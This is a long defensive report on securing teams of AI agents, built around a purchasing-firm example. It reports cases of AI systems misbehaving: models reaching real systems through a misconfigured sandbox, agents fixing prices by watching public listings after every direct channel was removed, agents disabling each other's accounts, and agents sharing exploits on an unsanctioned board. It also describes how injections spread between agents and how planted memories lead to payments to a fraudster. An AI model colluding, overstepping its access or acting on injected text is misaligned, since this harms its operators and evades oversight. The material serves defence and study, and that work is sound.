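| Ghosh's Tracekit Box | Individual coding jobs | Listed destinations | A person approves others, and a proxy adds keys |

OpenAI (2026) described its internal use of Codex in May, before the July intrusion and the stricter research rules that followed. The two policies are still compatible, because an employee's coding agent needs unfamiliar documentation more often than a model in a hacking test does, and OpenAI's ordinary products have safeguards that the company removes for such tests.

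In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic set out its practices for hacking tests that partners run with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. Its models had earlier reached real systems from an outside tester's sandbox that someone had mistakenly left open to the internet. Anthropic follows the practices internally and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. They do not cover customers who use models with the normal safeguards, so the purchasing firm would not have to follow them.

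The practices require a hardened sandbox, keys kept outside it, and a check of the settings before every evaluation. Before a run, testers should have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the test is solvable, because a model is more likely to look for a way around an impossible task. The prompt must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." If it says instead that the model has no access, a network misconfiguration would make that statement false, and the model may then treat real systems as simulated. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model goes out of scope.

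Anthropic's own review supports checking the settings repeatedly. Anthropic searched records of recent internal tests that used its sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It found misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The search relied on automated monitors, which may have missed cases. There is less evidence for Ghosh's system. It passed 13 checks on a real machine, but these tested whether particular controls worked, not whether a capable agent could defeat them.

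A purchasing firm could adopt part of the strictest approach with little effort. The program that compares delivery prices needs no network access, because the harness can give it the quotes and collect the result. Tools outside the sandbox can then handle mail and orders, using credentials that the program never receives.

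## Messages between agents and how bad instructions spread

Separate sandboxes stop the purchasing agent's sub-agents from opening one another's files, but the sub-agents still have to report the prices they find. Each report is text that enters the purchasing agent's model with the rest of its input. An instruction in a report can therefore pass between agents over a connection the operator opened on purpose, without any code leaving its sandbox.

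### How agents exchange work

The purchasing agent is a coordinator. It gives each sub-agent a brief, and the sub-agents never contact one another. Anthropic's developer guide, *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, lists several alternatives. In an agent team, long-running agents work in parallel on separate parts of a job. In Anthropic's Claude Code, teammates can message each other directly and share a task list. A message bus, or broker, is a program that forwards messages to the agents that have subscribed, so the sender doesn't have to specify recipients. Agents can also work from shared state, such as a folder or database in which each builds on what the others wrote. Systems often combine these patterns. In the design that Lazer and colleagues describe, the agents under a coordinator also share short-term memory.

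How agents are connected affects how far one bad message can spread. When a coordinator directs the sub-agents, a deceived sub-agent can reach the others only through the coordinator, but a deceived coordinator can reach all of them. A message broker may deliver the bad message to every subscriber at once, and a shared folder keeps it available to agents that start later.

### What a signature on a message proves

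Encrypting and signing messages between agents protects them in transit and proves who sent them, but doesn't make their instructions safe to follow, as with the injected order for 10,000 brackets. If a sub-agent copies an injected sentence from a supplier's catalogue into its report, it signs that sentence along with the rest, and the signature is valid.

Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden instructions to rank that supplier first and to pass the advice on. The purchasing agent reads the email and then writes the day's briefs for its sub-agents. If the injection has worked, every brief includes the advice. A cautious model might have ignored the advice in an outsider's email, but the sub-agents receive it from their own principal, over an authenticated connection, in the same form as any legitimate task. They follow it and repeat it in their reports, and perhaps in a price comparison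 in a shared folder, where an agent from the accounts department reads it. A copy in stored memory can also carry the advice into a later session.

The chain can break at any of these steps. The purchasing agent may leave the sentence out when it summarises the email, or a sub-agent may return only a price. An injection spreads only if agents copy it as well as obey it, which is harder to achieve than a single bad action.

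Making agents more suspicious of one another is not enough. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could have caught the liar. As the lying increased, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

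Another of Anthropic's tests rewarded trust between agents. Four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Distrusting everyone would protect an agent from the liar, but would also make it ignore correct information from a colleague.

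### From email worms to shared files

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Morris II (2024), named after a 1988 internet worm, used a text prompt that copied itself between AI email assistants. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes these assistants as automatically indexing incoming mail and retrieving old messages when drafting new ones. When an assistant retrieved an email containing the prompt, it could copy the prompt into its draft and so pass it to the next assistant. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II with showing that such spread is feasible. Prompt Infection, also from 2024, showed that malicious instructions could pass through direct messages between models.

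In control-flow hijacking, injected text changes which agent the coordinator calls next or what task it assigns. This lets an attacker who can reach only a harmless web-reading agent use one that runs code. Jha, Triedman and colleagues got such attacks past defences in which another model checked whether each step served the user's original request (*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). Such checks are difficult because a harmful step can look like a sensible way to finish the task.

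Experiments in 2026 have mostly used agents with persistent files or memory. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested five models with attacks that spread through group messages and changes to configuration files. *Mind Viruses* (2026) used language models to evolve ideas that spread through teams of coding agents and simplified chains of agents. The test conditions in both papers favoured the attacker. The agents in *Mind Viruses* could talk freely for ten or more turns and had editable system prompts (their standing instructions). *AgentWorm* acknowledges that ordinary traffic in a busy channel would make the malicious text less prominent, and that a person might notice a strange request to change a configuration.

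*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives detailed figures on how an injection spreads between agents that are not directly connected. It simulates workplaces and households in which each person has a private assistant built on OpenClaw. The assistants cannot message one another and share no memory, but they read, write and edit files that their users exchange. The 36 test settings had 3 to 12 people each, and every run began with one file containing an injection. An assistant counted as infected if its memory kept the attacker's goal, which could be as mild as a preference for a soft drink or as serious as repeatedly running the attacker's software. Infection from the original file was the first hop, infection from a file written by a first-hop assistant was the second, and so on.

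| Model used by every assistant | Assistants infected | Runs with at least one infection | Runs reaching four hops | Chance of infection on reading an infected file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% | 100% |

The models differed more in whether the chain continued than in whether the first file infected anyone. If each further hop has the same probability p, the share of runs reaching hop h is the share reaching the first hop multiplied by p^(h−1). For GPT-5.6 Luna, 80% of runs reached the first hop and p was about 0.71, so the predicted share reaching four hops is 0.80 × 0.71³, or 29%. The observed share was a little lower, partly because some simulated workflows ended before the chain did. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, p was 0.98, and nearly all chains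 stopped because the simulation ended or no assistants were left to infect.

Larger simulations had 30 assistants and started with three infected files. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Just over half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the fifth that spread the attack most caused 69% of transmissions. One file was still infecting assistants that read it 41 time steps after it was written, so clearing the assistants' memories would not have ended the outbreak.

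These figures are for a determined attacker facing weak defaults. The researchers tuned the attack to each model, which took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped tuning it for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second hop about 20% of the time. The main version of the attack also needed assistants to contact a service run by the attacker. Without that service, the injected text degraded as assistants paraphrased it. Every assistant in a run used the same model. A mixed population might slow the spread, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name.

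There is some evidence from outside such simulations. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that injections able to copy themselves into email, files and Slack messages emerged while the company was training its models against attacks. OpenAI saw no effect beyond simulated tools. The paper also cites a count by Riegler and Gautam of 506 Moltbook posts containing injections aimed at AI readers within 72 hours. The count measures attempts, and many of the agents that read those posts may have ignored the injections.

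### Formats, separation and labels

One defence is to limit messages to fixed fields that cannot hold an instruction. A sub-agent might return only a supplier number, a part number, a price and a delivery date, and an ordinary program would reject anything else. This blocks injected sentences, but it also blocks useful warnings, such as a note that the price applies only to large orders. Adding a comments field for these warnings would let instructions through again. With or without that field, the program would accept a false price, because it is a valid number.

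A stronger defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues have one model write the plan as a short program, using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a price. The program uses those values without showing them to the planning model, so a supplier's email cannot add a step to the plan. Jha and colleagues apply a similar idea to teams of agents by fixing in advance which agents may call which others.

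This makes the agent less flexible, because the plan has to exist before the agent reads any email. If a supplier writes that its catalogue has moved, the agent can respond only if the plan allowed for that. An email can also still supply a wrong value, such as a fraudster's account number, to a step already in the plan.

Training a model to give its operator's instructions priority over other text is an easier but weaker form of separation. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* points out that this does not directly address text that an agent saves in a file and later reloads on a schedule. The paper also found that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one. Conventional integrity controls focus on who may change a file, but the harm can begin when an agent opens the file, because the contents become part of the agent's input.

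Another approach is to track where data came from. Each item carries a label, such as "supplier email", and anything derived from it keeps the label. The order system can then let supplier text set a price but not a bank account. Labels would also help with the sub-agents' briefs, because the advice to favour one supplier would still be labelled "supplier email" when it reached them, even though the purchasing agent had sent it.

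A model mixes everything it reads, so a safe system has to give all of the model's output the label of its least trusted input. Once the purchasing agent has read one supplier email, everything it writes in that session counts as supplier text. The firm must then refuse a lot of useful work or let someone remove labels. Labels also record only where text came from, so an honest supplier's mistake keeps its trusted label. A message from another organisation may arrive with whatever labels the sender chose.

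A classifier can approximate this tracking by judging from the wording whether an instruction seems to come from someone other than the user. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested one as a check before an assistant saved anything to memory. The classifier flagged every infected memory from the main attack, along with 4 of 24 harmless ones. The result is promising, but the researchers had tuned the attack against a harness without this check, and an attacker who knew about it could try other wording.

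### Enforcement in the network

Because a deceived agent is a poor judge of what it should send, Tran and colleagues move that decision out of the agent and into the network. Each agent gets a sidecar, a separate program that handles all its messages, tool calls and outside requests. A central control plane, which the agents cannot reach, holds the policy and distributes it to the sidecars. The idea comes from earlier office network designs such as Ethane (2007), in which a central controller set the rules and simple switches enforced them.

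By default, an agent can't send anything. For a task, it gets a permission that specifies the destination, the kind of data and the purpose, and that the firm can withdraw. Suppose the purchasing agent writes to one supplier's agent and includes a rival supplier's bid. The sidecar first determines what sort of check the message needs. Fixed rules settle clear cases, such as a forbidden destination. A slower "semantic engine" handles cases that depend on context, considering the agent's role, the task, the sensitivity of the data and recent exchanges. The sidecar then allows the message, removes the bid, blocks the message or refers it to a person.

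The policies draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is and on what terms it passes. Sharing medical details that are appropriate in a health app with a restaurant-booking service is a violation. This approach addresses the problem of telling an approved recipient too much.

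The design requires a check on every action, and the checks that depend on context are slow and resource-intensive. Somebody also has to write policies precise enough to enforce. Tran and colleagues present a reference design without measurements, so the delay and the error rate are unknown. They acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the semantic engine through the context the agent supplies, and that the sidecar cannot control data once it leaves the firm. Sub-agents that start during a task also make it hard to set the rules in advance.

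The design filters only what agents send, so the supplier's email would still reach the purchasing agent. Inspecting incoming messages is harder because a malicious sender can choose a channel that the sidecar cannot read. Tran and colleagues suggest that senders attach verifiable labels agreed beforehand, which would require suppliers to cooperate. Within the firm, filtering outgoing messages can also protect the agents that receive them. The purchasing agent's sidecar could stop the bad advice before it reached the sub-agents, provided it recognised that the advice did not belong in a brief.

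### Channels nobody planned

A sidecar checks only the traffic that passes through it. Agents can also communicate through anything that one can write and another can read, such as a comments field in the stock database, a calendar entry or the name of a file. Security engineers call a route a covert channel if nobody intended it to carry messages.

Agents can coordinate even through information that has to be public. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game in which each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings board. The suppliers' agents that deal with the purchasing firm could coordinate in the same way, without sending any messages that could be intercepted.

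Agents can sometimes use an unplanned channel to settle a conflict. Anthropic also gave three agents the same program to convert, each into a different language, without telling them about one another. They took each other for saboteurs, disabled accounts and shut down competing processes. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents left apologies and explanations in text files or in notes attached to code changes, agreed on a truce and asked for a human. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

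Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test environment sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents used exploits others had shared there. An operator's diagram of intended connections would not include such a board. Making a shared store read-only closes the channel but also prevents any legitimate cooperation that depended on it.

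### A team of 1,000 agents

Large teams of agents need some shared record. When Anthropic's agents first tried to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. A specialised platform solved the problem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with general-purpose tools.

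One agent led 999 helpers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which had no internet access and could connect only to a gateway outside the sandbox. The gateway passed on calls to the model and requests to a shared code repository and database. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

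The shared notes could in principle have carried a bad instruction to the whole team, but the agents had no internet access through which a stranger's text could arrive. Each proof also had to pass an independent grader using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the team did not have to trust a helper's claim that a statement was proved.

Martin calls the run a toy experiment. It is good evidence that a large team can cooperate through one controlled gateway, but because there was no attacker, it provides little evidence about whether such a team would resist a spreading injection. A purchasing firm could copy the separate machines and the gateway. It could also check a sub-agent's reported price against the supplier's own portal, but it has no tool that can verify a supplier's claim that steel is about to run short the way Lean verifies a proof.

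## Limits on rate, spending and the number of agents

A purchasing agent that cannot check a supplier's claims will sometimes act on a false one. Limits on how fast it works, how much it spends and how many sub-agents it starts restrict the damage it can do before somebody notices, though they do not prevent the mistake. If a counter outside the agent enforces these limits, an attacker cannot raise them by persuading the agent.

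### The token bucket

Network services commonly limit requests with a token bucket. Its tokens are only a count and have nothing to do with access tokens or with the word fragments that a language model reads. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per unit of time until it is full. Each request uses one token. When none are left, the service refuses further requests or makes them wait. In a time t, the most requests that can pass is

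b + r × t

because a client can empty a full bucket and then use every token that arrives in that time.

Suppose the stock database gives the purchasing agent a bucket that holds 20 tokens and gains one a minute. After a quiet night the bucket is full, so at seven in the morning the agent can look up 20 parts at once, and then one a minute. It can make at most 20 + 1 × 60 = 80 queries in the first hour and 20 + 1 × 1,440 = 1,460 in 24 hours. A cap of 80 queries per clock hour would be looser, since the agent could make 80 in the minute before eight o'clock and 80 in the minute after. The bucket would allow at most 22 in those two minutes.

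### Why counting requests is not enough

A request limit works well when requests cost about the same, but an agent's calls to its model vary widely in cost. One call might contain 500 tokens and the next 500,000, which costs a thousand times as much at the same price per token. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) cites a single call of up to 2 million tokens, made by a component that observed the agent's work.

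Calls also get more expensive as a session goes on, because the harness resends the earlier text each time. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the total number of input tokens processed over N calls as N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2, where P is the number of tokens in the first call and T is the number each tool result adds. With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten calls process 65,000 tokens and a hundred calls process 5.15 million, about 79 times as many. Compaction and discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, but the number of calls still doesn't predict it well.

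Many agent frameworks offer a maximum number of steps, which operators use as a spending limit. Khan tested the step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen against a spending cap of about half a US cent. Spending exceeded the cap by up to 1,395%, depending on how wordy the model was.

Some harm takes only one call, such as a payment to a fraudster, and some builds up slowly enough to stay within any reasonable rate limit. An agent that places one £4,000 order a day, when only larger orders need approval, spends £20,000 in a working week.

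### Budgets

A budget is a total that an agent uses up and that resets only when a new task or period starts. An agent needs several budgets because each limits only one kind of loss.

| Budget | Possible limit for the purchasing agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | 2 million a day | The cost of the tools it calls |
| Money | £20 a day on computing, £5,000 on orders | A leaked bid, which costs nothing to send |
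| Time | Two hours of running time per task | A mistake that takes seconds |
| Data sent out | 5 megabytes a day | A rival's price, which is a few characters long |
| Irreversible acts | Two orders and one new payee a day | The first bad order |

Computing and purchases need separate spending limits, since a runaway loop could cost £200 in computing without coming near a £5,000 limit on purchases. Time spent waiting may also need different treatment from time spent running. An agent that waits three days for a supplier's reply costs almost nothing, so a limit on elapsed time would end its task needlessly.

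A spending limit on computing is hard to enforce because the exact cost of a call is not known until the model has finished writing. Many tools add up the cost after each call returns, so they let through one call too many, and that call may be expensive. Khan's software instead estimates the most a call could cost and refuses the call if the budget cannot cover it. Otherwise, it deducts that amount in advance and refunds the difference afterwards. The default estimate set aside four to six times the actual cost, so an agent with £20 might have to stop making calls with much of the money unspent. A more exact estimate removed nearly all the excess but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Even the cautious default estimate can be too low for reasoning models, whose providers also charge for hidden text that the requested output limit does not cover.

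### Sub-agents and shared limits

If the purchasing agent starts five sub-agents and each of those starts five more, there are 31 agents in total. A third level of sub-agents adds 125, bringing the total to 156. If each agent may spend £2, the task can cost £62 with two levels of sub-agents and £312 with three, even though every agent keeps to its limit. Request limits multiply too. If each of the 31 agents has its own bucket of 20 tokens, together they can send the stock database 620 queries at once.

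A maximum depth and a maximum number of sub-agents per agent keep the total finite, but a limit on the whole task is more direct. Agents checking separately cannot enforce that limit, just as two agents that are each allowed to buy one item can together buy two. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives two remedies, a central ledger that checks the total before every purchase and a fixed share of the total for each agent. With fixed shares, an agent that runs out cannot use what another has left over.

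The ledger also needs a lock so that it handles one request at a time. When Khan had several agents draw on a shared counter, they exceeded the cap in all 30 runs without a lock and in none of the 30 runs with one.

An agent with a fixed share of the budget needs a rule for dividing it among its sub-agents. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires each agent's budget to cover its own costs, including retries, plus the budgets of all the sub-agents it starts. If the purchasing agent has £20 and keeps £5 for itself, it can give its five sub-agents £3 each, and anything a sub-agent starts has to fit within its £3. An agent with no sub-agents cannot spend more than its budget, so neither can the agent above it, and so on up to the purchasing agent, which limits the cost of the task to £20 however many agents there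 are.

The software running the agents has to track their total spending, because a budget written into an access token does not limit the total by itself. *AIP* (2026) proposes a delegation protocol in which a token can include a spending limit, such as 50 cents, but the service that checks the token keeps no running total. An agent could therefore pass the check many times with the same token.

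Limits also need to apply to each owner's total across tasks. A limit per task covers the purchasing agent and its sub-agents, but a manager who starts ten tasks gets ten budgets, and so does an agent that can start tasks by itself. For work that passes through several agents, *Bounded Agents* attaches the budget to the delegation chain. Its six ceilings include limits on levels of delegation, irreversible effects and computing costs. Infrastructure outside the agents tracks usage, and the ceilings can only fall as authority moves down the chain.

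Delegation chains can overlap. If the purchasing and accounts departments share one price-comparison agent, somebody has to decide which department pays for it. A sub-agent may also crash after making a paid call but before reporting the cost, then restart under a new process identity. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) deals with both problems and treats the remaining budget as a permission that moves between agents. When spending authority moves to a sub-agent, the system removes the same amount from the parent in the same step, so a crash cannot leave both holding it.

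### Loops and retry storms

Two agents can keep replying to each other indefinitely. The purchasing agent thanks a supplier's agent for a quote, the supplier's agent acknowledges the thanks, and each message prompts another. Email programs avoid this by not answering messages marked as automatic, but an agent's email may not be marked. A rate limit only slows the exchange. At one message a minute, the purchasing agent could still send 1,440 a day, each costing more than the last as the conversation grew. A maximum number of replies per conversation would end the exchange. An agent can also loop on its own, like the one in the live study that left background programs running.

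A retry storm occurs when a service fails and its clients keep it overloaded by repeating their requests. Conventional clients wait longer after each failure and add a random delay so that they do not all retry at once. Retry storms are harder to prevent with agents because several layers may retry independently. If five sub-agents each request a call four times, and the harness tries each request three times, the failing service receives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 requests instead of five. The model may also reword its request after each error, which a filter for exact repeats will miss.

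Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, reported publicly between 2023 and 2026 by users of 21 software projects. The worst cost one user about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days to a fault in Claude Code that made it repeatedly compact its text. Khan's full catalogue of 110 entries also includes missing features and requests for them. Retry loops account for 27 entries and multiplying sub-agents for 11, though two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately. Because Khan searched for projects with cost problems, the catalogue shows that these failures recur in unrelated software, but not how common they are.

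### Inputs designed to run up costs

An attacker can cause the same waste on purpose by making a victim pay for a large amount of unnecessary computing, which is called a denial-of-wallet attack. Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the replies of a tool the operator has already approved, such as the purchasing agent's currency converter. The replies have the right format but are far too long, and they prompt the agent to call the tool again. The harness keeps the replies, so the operator pays for the extra text again at every later step.

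Across 243 runs with six families of models, the total input in a session reached as much as 14,293 times the input of its first call. That ratio sounds worse than it is, because the total was 2,575 times the first call even in the example with a hundred ordinary calls. Money is a better measure: the most expensive attack cost $3.40, while the most expensive harmless session cost 2.5 cents. An attacker would have to repeat the attack many times to hurt a firm, and Zhang and colleagues did not estimate how often anyone tries.

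Such an attack can be hard to notice because the agent may still do its job. The purchasing firm would get its brackets at the right price and find the problem on its next computing bill. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes attacks through tools that leave the agent's final answer correct, and reports that monitoring the agent's outputs and actions rarely detects them. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on attacks of this kind has found costs per query up to 658 times higher.

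The simplest defence is to delete old tool results, but an agent often needs them. When Zhang and colleagues deleted them, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When they compressed the results instead, it completed 10 of 12 with one model provider and 11 of 12 with another. They also added checks before the next call to the model, covering the size of the text, its growth, the number of further calls and total spending. These checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the checks would stop a live attacker, who could adapt to the limits. In a random sample of 95 public MCP projects, only 17 had any safeguard of this kind and only one limited cost.

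### How high normal spending can be

To catch runaway spending, an operator has to know what ordinary spending looks like, and it can be very high. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, put the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. That daily figure is more than the worst loss in Khan's catalogue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

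Few other firms will see such figures, because OpenAI sells the models and probably pays much less than list price. But the speed of the change matters to anyone setting a limit. Fortune (2026) reported a median of a little over $600 a day in mid-August, and Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found growth at a pace that fits the October figure. A daily cut-off set in August at three times the median, about $1,800, would have looked generous then, but by October it would have stopped the median researcher's agents before the end of an ordinary day.

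### Automatic cut-offs

A cut-off stops an agent when it reaches a limit. It can take effect in the middle of any step with nobody watching, unlike a shutdown by a person. The purchasing agent might cancel an expensive order for brackets and reach its budget before placing the cheaper one, leaving the factory with no brackets on the way. Software often handles this badly. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's kit for building agents on what happens when an agent runs out of steps: "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

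A cut-off also gives an attacker a way to stop the agent. A supplier could send oversized replies that use up the day's budget by nine in the morning, so that the agent misses a rival's offer that expires at noon. Zhang and colleagues point out that without a budget, the same attack runs up the bill instead of causing an outage. An outage is usually better than a growing bill for routine purchasing, because a person can place the urgent orders, but it could easily be worse for an agent that keeps a hospital's servers running.

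Chen and colleagues try to limit both kinds of damage. Their design divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a budget that retries cannot renew. Before the next subtask begins, trusted software checks the last one's result against the business's own records, such as the order database, rather than relying on the agent's report. If a subtask uses up its budget, the agent keeps its confirmed progress and can try again using a small shared recovery pool that cannot be refilled. An attacker who drains the pool can still stop the task, but cannot make it use more than the budgets and the pool combined. The method needs a plan prepared in advance, so it suits reordering a known part better than finding a new supplier.

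A deliberate stoppage does more harm when agents share a limit. If all of a firm's agents draw on one owner's budget, a supplier who exhausts it through the purchasing agent also stops the payroll agent. Giving the payroll agent its own share of the budget prevents this, but leaves that money idle on days when the purchasing agent needs more.

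## Configuration, stored memory and add-ons

Spending caps and rate limits protect the firm only while nobody changes them. They are part of the agent's configuration, which is everything that persists between sessions and affects what the agent will do. The old nightly ordering program's configuration was in one file. The purchasing agent's configuration is spread over more places, and much of it can change without an engineer's involvement.

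| Part of the configuration | For the purchasing agent | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release that the harness calls | The firm, or the model company |
| Standing instructions | Ask before any order above £5,000 | The operator, and in some harnesses the agent |
| Tools | Mailbox, stock database, order system | The operator, or a tool's supplier |
| Permissions and limits | What it may order, and how much it may spend | The operator |
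| Schedules | The start at seven each morning | The operator, the agent or an add-on |
| Add-ons | A package for reading suppliers' catalogues | The operator, or its publisher through an update |
| Stored memory | Notes on prices, contacts and past orders | The agent, often after reading outsiders' text |

Changes to configuration and add-ons are rare enough for a person to review. Stored memory changes in every session, so few operators will read each new note.

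### Why stored memory is on the list

OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent from the two-week live study, keeps its configuration in ordinary files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three groups. Capability files are add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, and they contain instructions and often scripts. Identity files describe the agent's character, its owner and its operating rules. The knowledge group is a memory file of facts and preferences. The harness loads these files into the model's input at the start of every session, and the agent can edit them as it works. Text the agent adds to them can therefore influence its behavior in later sessions, just as text from the operator would.

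To compare the groups, Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw with live Gmail and Stripe accounts and tried to cause 12 kinds of harm, such as unauthorised refunds and deleted files. Averaged over four models, the attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time against an unaltered agent. The average rose to 64% when they altered the identity files, 68% when they added a harmful skill and 74% when they altered the memory. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but the success rate against it rose from 10% to between 33% and 55%. The researchers sent the prompts through Telegram, as an owner might, so they had more access than a supplier with only an email address.

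### From a planted note to a wrong payment

Suppose a fraudster emails the purchasing agent that a bracket supplier has a new bank account. No invoice is due, so the agent only notes the account number. At the weekend the harness merges its notes on that supplier, keeping the newest number and dropping the reference to the email. Ten days later the manager asks the agent to pay an invoice. The harness adds the merged note to the model's input, where it looks like an established company record, and the agent pays the fraudster.

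The attack works only if the agent writes the note, the harness retrieves it and the model uses it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately, using documents with hidden text refined against the models. In one setup, a separate program decided what to save, and the planted memories were meant to change an agent's later actions.

| Stage | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
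|---|---|---|
| The program saves the planted memory | 5.5% | 82.5% |
| The harness retrieves it for a related request | 94% | 95% |
| The agent acts on it once retrieved | 60% | 80% |
| All three, multiplied | 3% | 63% |

The products are consistent with the 3–66% range that Pulipaka and colleagues report for complete attacks across six models. Most of the difference between these two models is in the first row. When the model decided what to save and the planted memory was a preference or belief, GPT-5.5 saved it 99.8% of the time. The harness retrieved the planted memory only 13–18% of the time for unrelated requests, so an attacker has to guess what the user will ask about. This is easy with a purchasing agent because it will eventually pay its suppliers.

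An agent's vulnerability to malicious memories depends on its memory software as well as its model. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added one malicious passage to a tool's reply during the first task in a series. With GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems, the passage changed behaviour in later tasks in 15–46% of runs. Tuning its wording to each system raised the range to 30–71%. Some agents also recorded their own harmful actions as new memories, so deleting the original passage from memory would have left records that looked like precedents.

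Those agents began with empty memories. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 48 harmless conversations, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with one of the systems, because the planted text competed with everything else in memory. Short tests may therefore overstate the danger to an agent with a year of notes. However, a single success, such as one wrong payment, may be enough to cause harm, and with the most vulnerable system the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

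### Why screening the text fails

The fraudster's email contains a false account number but no suspicious command. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this kind of poisoning on a memory product built by Karunanidhi's own company. When plain false statements made up 1.2% of the stored memories, the share of questions the assistant answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The product's screening caught 83% of prompt injections in a separate test but rejected none of the 360 false statements, which it could not identify as false without access to the correct answers.

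The models have a similar weakness. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six models as a back-office assistant that pays suppliers and sends reports. Five of them saved something from 53% of the planted documents that plainly stated a new value, but from only 12% of those that told them outright to ignore an earlier setting. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that judging a memory by how reliable it sounds does not solve the problem, because a confident lie earns a high score. Its method instead caps trust in a memory at the level of trust in its source.

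Checking text before the agent saves it or passes it to a tool can still stop many attacks. In *Token-Flow Firewall*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the attack success rate to 12.5% on the OpenClaw test cases described above, compared with 14.7% for the best earlier defence they tested.

### Recording where a memory came from

A harness can record the origin of each memory as the agent writes it. It can then show this label to the model and rely on it to be cautious, or it can enforce a rule outside the model. Motwani's experiment compared the two approaches over 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items per model. Under the enforced rule, a memory that came from an outside document could not start any action. If a payment depended on such a memory, the harness asked the user to confirm the value, and then treated a confirmed value as the user's own.

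| Model | Attack success, no defence | Labels shown | Rule enforced | Requests completed without asking the user, no attack: no defence | The same, labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
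| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% |

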